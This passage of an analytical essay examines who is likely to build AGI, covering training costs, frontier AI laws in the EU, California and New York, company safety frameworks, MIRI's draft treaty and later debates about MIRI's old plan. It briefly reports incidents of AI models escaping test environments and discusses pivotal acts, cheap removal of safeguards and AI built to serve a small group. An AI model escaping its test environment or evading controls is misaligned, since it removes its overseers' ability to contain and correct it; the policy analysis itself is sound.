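Small reductions in this error brought large gains in ability. Our World in Data attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to scaling up existing systems. SIAI had expected progress to depend on insights that nobody could schedule, but a company with the scaling curve could estimate the error of the next model before paying to train it. Each further step costs many times more than the last, which favours whoever can raise the most money.

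OpenAI's founders started discussing a company in 2017, before either study existed, so these measurements did not cause that decision. The studies are more likely to have influenced Anthropic. Amodei was an author of both and Kaplan led the second, and within about a year they had helped found a company whose plan relied on training very large models. Their disagreements with OpenAI over safety explain why they left, but not why they needed so much computing.

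Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in computing since then. According to Epoch AI, training costs multiply by 3.5 each year, while the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys multiplies by 1.49. Together, these imply that computing grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, uses Epoch AI's data to chart the record cost of a training run. That record has risen from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions now, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023.

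When SIAI and MIRI were making their plans, a charity could afford the computing for a record-breaking model. Their assumption about cost was reasonable for the AI of the time but became wrong within a few years. Hibbard's five-billion-dollar computer, which must have looked extravagant in 2003, was a better forecast of later costs.

A company's total bill is far larger than the cost of any one run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In those three months, Anthropic spent about as much as Sutskever had thought all the hardware for AGI might cost. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, ten times the sum that respondents in 2009 thought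 would make little difference, though much of it pays for running products rather than research.

Companies also produce nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI selects for their performance, historical importance or citations. Industry made 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, or 91.6%, and academia made one. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list doesn't include every model, and a small team with a strange new method would not appear on it until other people noticed the results.

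Epoch AI counted five laboratories at the frontier of computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. Only OpenAI and DeepMind were among the large projects in a 2020 survey of AGI projects. Meta appeared in the survey through a research project called CommAI, and Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. A list of projects can go out of date quickly, even when it includes nearly every large one.

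### One training run and SIAI's budget

The cost of a training run is roughly the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price per chip. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million hours on H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to $492 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was $490 million, and a second method, based on the cost of buying and powering the chips, gave the same figure.

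xAI trained the model at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, which according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* had more than 200,000 chips. If each one counts as an H100 and all of them worked on Grok 4, the run lasted about 51 days. In 2011 SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year.

| | Grok 4's training run | SIAI's spending for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $490 million | $500,000 |
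| H100-hours at $2 each | about 246 million | 250,000 |
| Time on 200,000 chips | 51 days | 75 minutes |

SIAI would have needed 980 years to pay for the run, or about 700 after adjusting for inflation. The organization, now called MIRI, is richer today, but paying for the run would still take 75 years of spending at its 2024 level. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists its expenses for that year as $6.51 million.

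These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI estimated the chip-hours largely from xAI's vague public statements. They also leave out staff and the many experiments a company runs before the final attempt, so they understate what a newcomer would have to pay. Even at half the estimated cost, SIAI could not have afforded the run.

### What small groups can do now

Matching last year's best model is much cheaper than building this year's. Epoch AI found that the price of using a language model of a given ability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that models that run on consumer hardware match the best models' performance within a year. These findings concern running a finished model, but training has become more efficient too. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several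 benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The improvement came from cleaning and selecting the training data.

Small groups can also start from somebody else's work. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers their models learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. In October 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Another shortcut is to train a new model on the answers of a rival's model, which Quartz reports can reproduce that model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. American companies accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this without permission.

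Both shortcuts require someone else to have built the original, so they help small groups catch up but not take the lead. How much this matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If one project can outgrow the rest of the world in weeks, a rival six months behind is too late to compete. If progress stays gradual, a dangerous ability may first appear at a large company and reach thousands of small groups within the year. A safety plan could then be right about who builds the first AGI and still fail because it didn't cover the groups that built one later.

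A newcomer with enough money can still rent AI chips, because the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's supply. But Epoch AI expects that the laboratories' share may become much larger within a few years.

A small team can also be well funded. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September with about ten employees and another $2 billion the following year. The team was as small as those Yudkowsky had imagined, but its first funding round equalled 2,000 years of SIAI's spending. The old picture of a small team combined few people with little money, which have different consequences for strategy. Outreach is easier when there are only ten people to persuade, and a company with billions of dollars has investors and chip suppliers whom a government can find.

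AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may reduce the number of people needed still further. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction. The lone-genius scenario requires one person clever enough to do everything, but this researcher had a team's worth of labour on demand.

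But the researcher worked for Anthropic and the agents ran on its models. An outsider who wants the same help has to buy it from a large company, which can see the requests, raise the price or close the account. An open-weight model avoids that dependence, but it is some months behind, and running dozens of copies still takes a lot of hardware. Mathematical proof also suits agents unusually well, because software can check every step. When Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own research in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

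### The price of an undiscovered method

A few companies now have the most computing power, spend the most money and release nearly all the notable models. Overtaking them with the same methods would cost billions of dollars, which rules out a charity of SIAI's size.

However, records of cost cover only methods that people have tried. Byrnes expects researchers to train a human-level AI on about ten data-centre chips once somebody discovers a more brain-like method, and the price of Grok 4's method is no evidence against that estimate. Renting ten H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $175,000 a year, roughly a third of what SIAI spent in 2011. SIAI's whole budget that year would have covered 28, close to the limit of 32 that Greenblatt set for the basement scenario.

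The failures of small teams are slightly better evidence. At least 53 projects with about 15 people or fewer were trying to build AGI in 2020, and none is known to have succeeded. This counts somewhat against the idea that the necessary insight is easy to find, but less against the idea that it exists, since many of the 53 were hobbies or had barely begun. A project that found the insight might also go unnoticed, because it might need too few chips to stand out in data on computing. The 2017 search missed 24 small teams that were already at work.

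## Laws, company policies and treaty drafts that presuppose large companies

A rule has to specify who must follow it, so its definitions are evidence of whom its drafters expected to deal with. Little such evidence exists from before 2022, because people who worried about AGI rarely asked for rules.

### The turn to slowing down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people worried about AI had not tried to slow it down. Grace (2022) described a community that feared AI might kill everyone and had worked for about fifteen years on designing a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it too ambitious to stop others from building a dangerous one.

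Grace had heard many reasons. Some people said careful developers would slow down and reckless ones, or China, would not. Others thought the world could never coordinate, or that regulators would not understand the technology. Many were friends with researchers at the AI companies and feared losing influence over them. Grace also suspected less flattering motives. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their lives, and some hated to sound like Luddites or found the work too interesting to oppose.

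This list does not mention an unknown programmer, and friendship with the builders is a reason only for someone who knows who they are. By 2022, then, people at least in Grace's circle were neglecting regulation while expecting well-known companies to build AGI. Even Byrnes, who expects a small group to build AGI, gave a different reason in a passage Grace quoted, where he thought regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases.

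Small developers did have another role in Yudkowsky's argument. He had written earlier that year that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that weaker and weaker groups would be able to do the same as chips spread and methods improved. His argument no longer required a small team to build AGI first, only that one would build it eventually, which made any delay temporary.

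Grace thought a delay of a couple of years could be valuable, because safety research would continue and politics might change. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. She also pointed out that countries often hold back valuable technologies. Many have restricted human cloning without an explicit agreement, and American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year.

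She doubted, too, that AI developers were in an ordinary arms race. In one of her games, two players each choose whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone can take 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player 10 units instead. A player's average result is:

| | The other builds | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
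| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You do not | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. With the same costs and prizes, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. Between those figures, the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do, so it helps if they know each other and can talk.

Grace published the essay three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release probably helped her find an audience, but she already had the idea and had been arguing the point with people for months.

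In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In 2015 the institute had asked only for research. The new request assumed that the developers were large companies, because few other organisations could have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4.

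Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that some of the other early signatures were fake, because people had shared the letter on social media before it was ready. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

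### How laws identify a developer

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York all identified the most dangerous models by the number of operations used to train them. The table gives their main rules as of early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Other test | The European Commission can add smaller models | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
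| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

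According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the 10²⁵ figure creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the European market. A developer that reaches the figure, or learns that it will, has two weeks to tell the Commission, and may argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies. A much lower figure, 10²³, helps determine which models' developers have basic duties, such as keeping technical documents and respecting copyright.

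The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A unit that size might keep up with a handful of companies, but it could not inspect thousands of small groups.

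New York's registration rules are even more plainly written for companies. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer must list its offices, its main owners and three contacts for officials, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The law exempts universities' academic research, and its definition of a "person" excludes government bodies. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A national project of the kind Tomasik expected would therefore fall largely outside both laws.

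Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all these state laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House has urged it to do so.

### If a method needs a hundredth of the computation

Suppose a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and costs $490 million, the estimated price of Grok 4's training run. All three laws cover it. Someone then finds a way to reach the same ability with a hundredth of the computation, or 5 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same price per operation, the new model costs $4.9 million, about ten times what SIAI spent in 2011.

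| Who uses the new method | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with no revenue | Basic duties only, unless the Commission adds the model | No duties |
| A company with $10 billion in revenue | The same | No duties for this model |

Revenue makes no difference, because the American laws apply the revenue test only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large company that also has a model above that threshold must publish a safety framework, but only for its models above the threshold. California encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving smaller models. In Europe, the Commission could add the new model to its list, but the developer would not have to notify the Commission, so officials would first have to learn of the danger some other way.

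A developer might also build a cheap model by training it on a larger model's answers. New York's original law counted such a model as a frontier model, but the text from the New York State Senate limited the main duties to developers that had spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total. The start-up would have met neither threshold, so those duties would not have applied to it. The amended law dropped both the spending thresholds and the clause about models trained this way.

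Another shortcut is to modify an open-weight model. California adds the computation for the modification to the computation for the original model. The European guidelines usually treat somebody who modifies a model as a new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original computation, which is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations for the model in this example. Someone could remove its safeguards with far less. One EU rule does help, because it means that smaller versions of a general-purpose model keep their basic duties, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

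Large companies would probably use all their usual computing power with the new method, so the laws would still cover their best models. The laws would not cover the much larger number of developers who could then reach last year's level of ability, a gap that is serious mainly if takeoff is gradual.

A fall of this size could happen without a single large discovery. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, it would reach a hundredth of its original level in a little over four years. Lawmakers expected some change of this kind. The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology makes that necessary. Changing California's thresholds takes a new law, but the state's Department of Technology must send legislators recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14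 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department reviewed comments received before June 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### Whom legislators could see and reach

These thresholds should not be read as forecasts. In SB 53, California's legislators regulated the developers they considered most dangerous at the time. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

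Lobbying also affected the figures. An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that the bill's supporters made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computation threshold, and ended the attorney general's power to change who was covered. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The $500 million figure is therefore partly the result of a bargain, and is not evidence that legislators thought a company with $400 million in revenue was harmless.

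Practical convenience also mattered. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Computation and revenue make both easier because companies record them in contracts and accounts.

Other tests would cover different companies. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, included tests of market value, capital raised, research spending and staff numbers. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) noted that a company would also need control of AI above some level of capability. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, employed a few dozen people and sold nothing would be too small for most of SB 53's duties, even if it trained an enormous model, but it would meet the proposed test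 of $1 billion in capital. SB 53 and the ballot measure were both written with companies in mind, but they use different criteria to identify powerful ones.

The thresholds reflect which developers legislators could identify and regulate in 2025 and 2026. The first to build AGI may or may not be among them.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly audits. In November 2026 his administration recommended even stronger powers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing throughout training, emergency shutdowns on the state's orders, and a limit on AI that designs its own successors. A changed view of who would build the most powerful AI can't explain the reversal,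 because in both years everyone in the dispute expected large companies to build it. The governor's office instead cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments.

These are still recommendations. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observed the day before they were published that no California law required frontier models to meet a safety standard before release, and that the US Justice Department would oppose a binding standard.

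### Rules that companies set for themselves

Anthropic published its own safety framework in 2023, before these laws, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. In such a framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and says what protections it will have in place before a model with that ability goes into use. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it.

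A capability threshold solves part of the problem in the worked example. If a company's new model can help someone make a weapon, the protections apply however little computation the model took to train. But a framework binds only the company that adopts it, and the start-up in the example might not have one and might not test for the ability at all.

Companies also have to judge their own results. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement, which is one reason to let evaluators inside the companies.

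In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit evaluator METR would have access much like employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

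In its first results under the arrangement, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's own August report had understated the acceleration. An outsider without that data could hardly have found this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers had to rely largely on METR's word.

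Examiners need a company with offices, records and managers willing to give them access, so they could not examine a secret project. Even among known companies, the ones that invite evaluators in may be those with the least to hide.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said Anthropic would use the time for security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

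The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible for one company among several, especially since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The delay could matter more if it persuades other companies to slow down, or if Anthropic uses the time to fix something important.

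On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a laboratory would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

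They suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower figure. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity would be the same for a model that predicted equally well using a hundredth of the computation. Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error and could become more capable without getting much better at predicting text.

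All these proposals can work only if there are few developers and they know about one another. Anthropic can risk pausing for six weeks only if it has some idea how close its rivals are, and companies can't negotiate a limit with a group they have never heard of. Altman, who had told Musk in 2015 that AI almost certainly could not be stopped, was now proposing a limit as the head of one of those few companies. He may have changed his mind about what is possible, but he also has much more influence over the result, and an established company can gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

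### MIRI's campaign for a halt

MIRI wants a much stricter limit. Yudkowsky thought the March 2023 letter asked for too little and did not sign it. In an article for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with governments tracking every advanced chip sold. He also expected training methods to become more efficient, so he wanted governments to lower the permitted amount of computation over time.

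MIRI's staff wrote a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could check its use. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

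The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a group that stayed below the chip limit could not break the training limit quickly unless it hid several clusters and connected them. The draft would also cover the cheap model in the worked example, which takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the limit. If a better method cut that number by another factor of a hundred, training would fall within the range that inspectors only monitor.

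In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He gave this as a reason for despair. The draft treaty aims for roughly such a halt, through chip controls and a ban on software research.

MIRI justified this turn mainly by arguing that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, rather than by citing a new view of who will build AGI. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, compares AI engineers with the operators at Chernobyl. Those operators neglected their safety manual, but they had one, and scientists understood their reactor. AI engineers have neither a manual nor a system that scientists understand. On this view, no developer's good intentions are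 enough, because an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people closest to it.

That removes the case for winning the race, whether the careful group is a charity, a company or a country. Who builds AGI still matters to MIRI because a treaty has to be enforced. Inspectors have a chance of finding a data centre full of scarce chips, and the treaty depends on nobody being able to build AGI without one. Frontier companies are known to rely on such data centres, which explains MIRI's choice of method, but its pessimism about alignment better explains why it wants a halt.

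The claim about intentions depends on that pessimism being justified. If careful engineers could make a superintelligence safe with another year's work, it would matter a great deal whether the leading developer was willing to take that extra year.

### One national project, or no race

Others want to reduce the number of developers to one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. This returned to the idea, common in earlier decades, that a well-funded institution would build AGI, although a national project would now probably absorb companies' staff and hardware.

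Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined how merging Western projects might affect the race with China. Western companies would no longer race each other, and combining their chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the technology. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and a government that had justified it as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. A merger could therefore either ease or intensify the race between the two countries.

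Forethought was more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and fewer outside experts could detect an AI secretly built to serve a small group. A government could impose checks but could also remove them later, whereas a company has to keep serving customers to survive. Forethought tentatively concluded that one project would probably be worse than several well-regulated ones, but called the question very uncertain.

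In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark argued against racing to build AGI, and in particular against a strategy Amodei had described that year. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny chips to its adversaries and use the resulting advantage to win them over. Tegmark expected China to speed up in response. He also thought developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the first country to build it would lose control along with everybody else. He called this a suicide race, a term Grace had used for a game in which building AI destroys both players.

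Tegmark proposed that each country set safety standards for its own benefit, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could develop "tool AI", which people can control, as fast as they liked, but could not develop AGI until they could quantify its risk, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. He thought that the United States and China would each want such standards whatever the other did, and could then press the rest of the world to adopt them.

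One reader suggested that the real disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. People who think AGI will probably escape human control have little reason to care which country builds it. Those who think humans will probably control it, but fear permanent dictatorship, may accept a dangerous race so that authoritarian governments don't win. Both sides expect large, visible developers but recommend opposite strategies.

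### Foreign developers, evasion and control

A country's own laws do not automatically bind its rivals. The EU partly addresses this by covering any company that offers a model in the EU, and companies based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. A foreign laboratory that stays out of the European market is harder to regulate. New York's law likewise applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

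Grace responded to worries about China by arguing that if fear of China is all that prevents the United States from slowing down, China can solve the problem by proposing that both countries slow down. She also thought people exaggerated the differences between countries, and pointed out that China imprisoned a scientist for editing the genes of babies. But human cloning and gene editing have never offered a country the decisive military advantage that AGI might.

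Evasion is a more serious problem for a treaty than for the state laws, because a single successful project might defeat the treaty. But inspectors today could concentrate on advanced chips, which few companies can make, whereas Shulman and Armstrong had expected inspectors to watch ordinary computers everywhere. Grace also argued that a rule can be worthwhile without stopping every project, since delaying most of them may allow enough time to make AI safer. This argument is less reassuring to anyone who shares MIRI's view of how much time is needed.

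Any authority strong enough to prevent evasion could also abuse its power. Under MIRI's draft, nobody would have a superintelligence, which avoids the danger that most worried Forethought, but governments would control most of the world's advanced computing. Supporters of the draft can answer that people with a few chips would be free to use them and existing AI would remain available.

The developer Byrnes expects, with ten data-centre chips, would fall below the limit of 16, so inspectors would have no reason to visit. Only the ban on research might stop such a group, and officials would have to enforce it against academics working on toy models.

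## Later accounts by participants and critics

Governments and companies now make rules for large developers, and some of the people who once planned around a small team building AGI have tried to explain why they did so. Some are defending an organisation or claiming credit for having objected to it. All of them know which companies succeeded, and several joined the field after the events they describe. Documents from the time confirm some of their recollections and correct others.

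### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, has criticised SIAI's strategy since 2004. He suggested then that it might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to make people more intelligent. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013, for a small team to build a world-altering Friendly AI, was bad even on what people knew at the time. He gave five reasons:

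- The team would have relied on its own new or disputed theory of metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether they can be true).
- It could easily have missed hidden dangers, so it could never have been confident enough to switch the AI on.
- Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted MIRI to do this if they had known about it.
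- The plan was likely to draw in competitors, as he thought it did with DeepMind and OpenAI, and it left people who wanted a pause struggling for attention.

The objection about hidden dangers depends most on the team being small. Suppose a design has five hidden flaws and each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing any given flaw. Ten reviewers working independently would find all five about 12% of the time, but a hundred would almost always find them all. Extra reviewers help much less if they share the same blind spots.

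Wei Dai compared the problem with cryptography, where people have found, years later, that published security proofs relied on false assumptions. Philosophy is harder to check, and a team working quickly and in secret would have had few outside reviewers. He concluded that a cautious team would never have launched its AI, making the plan pointless, and that a team willing to launch would have been reckless. Another participant replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure against certain attacks, even though many people wrongly trust their own designs.

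Wei Dai had raised the same worry years earlier. By his account, Yudkowsky said he was willing to try to solve all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI himself. Wei Dai asked how anyone would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

In 2013 Wei Dai raised a broader version of this concern with Muehlhauser. He argued that the reasonable proposals for making a Friendly AI project safer all seemed to multiply the resources it needed, so a careful team would fall further behind careless ones. He added that MIRI's workshops might attract people who came for the mathematics and went on to make AI more capable. He also asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous.

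Muehlhauser answered that he had always thought the problem extremely hard. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and said MIRI's value probably came from elsewhere. Still, he would rather have an AI with 120 points of safety work behind it than one with 40. Wei Dai was not sure the AI with more safety work would be better, because an AI with almost the right values might cause suffering that an indifferent one would not.

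These exchanges show that Wei Dai raised his objection at the time, before he adopted the term "illegible safety problems" for dangers that people easily miss.

### What MIRI had planned

Wei Dai's 2025 post at first described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce the risk of extinction. He changed the wording after discussing it with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017.

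In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Habryka, who described about ten years of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, remembered them trying to make technical progress, build a public field of research and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Habryka also saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build a powerful AI anyway to use it to prevent a catastrophe.

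Taylor recalled conversations at MIRI about pivotal acts, such as melting all the GPUs (the chips used to train AI). When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, colleagues told her the act had to be much bigger. But she was unsure to what extent MIRI expected to carry out such an act itself.

Older evidence shows that the plan to build a Friendly AI was real, at least for Yudkowsky. In a video that was online by 2011, he said his job was to work out how to build one and then "go and actually build one". He summarised SIAI's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser's own series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, treated a Friendly AI team as one option among several, along with raising awareness and studying ways to confine an AGI.

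Whether this amounted to taking over the world depends partly on who would have been in charge. In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined an operating system for the Solar System that would have had a great deal of power, but he expected the AI to hold that power, not the programmers.

Habryka and Wei Dai may both be right, since Habryka got to know MIRI around 2015 and Wei Dai was describing an earlier period. Another participant believed that in about 2016 MIRI deliberately changed its aim from designing an AI that would act on humanity's considered values to designing a limited one that would stabilise the world.

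MIRI then kept much of its research confidential for four or five years, so outsiders can't easily check what it intended. The earlier record is also incomplete. In 2013, Muehlhauser told Wei Dai that MIRI's strategy meetings kept returning to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but that nobody had written down. So if an argument is missing from the published plans, that is only weak evidence that the planners never considered it.

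### Whether another plan was better

Steven Byrnes, who still expects a small group to build AGI, gave the fullest defence of the old plan, though he described about a quarter of his defence as devil's advocacy. He agreed that the plan was very bad but argued that this mattered only if another plan was better. He thought a large international project, like a CERN for AI, would follow a fairer procedure but would still rely on disputed philosophy, ignore hidden dangers and put its key staff in a position to seize power. If it waited for the world's consent, somebody else would build AGI first. Byrnes expected such a project to do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010, and probably much worse.

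This defence relies on an assumption about who can build AGI. Byrnes thinks superintelligence requires ideas but not much computing power, so people can delay it but somebody will eventually build it. If it instead requires data centres that only a few companies can afford, governments have a better chance of stopping everyone else while an international project proceeds slowly. Unlike most people looking back, Byrnes states an assumption about who will build AGI and uses it to judge the strategy.

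Wei Dai's preferred alternative was to delay AI and increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, by cloning or embryo selection, so that they could work on Friendly AI as adults. Byrnes doubted this would help, arguing that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI and that having more of them might bring both sooner.

Yudkowsky had also considered enhancing human intelligence. In his chapter on global risk, he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might "switch jobs" if someone found a good enough method. He later moved much closer to Wei Dai's position. MIRI (2024) reported that he and Soares thought people should not try to align superintelligence at their current level of ability, and should enhance human intelligence first.

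Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it might be right to do so first, provided you really knew how to make it safe. Altman's 2015 email about Google contained similar reasoning. Wei Dai objected that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, so too many would think the exception applied to them. He also couldn't recall MIRI stating, while it pursued its plan, that nobody should build AGI.

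He also doubted that a pivotal act would last. If an AI destroyed every GPU, he argued, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume.

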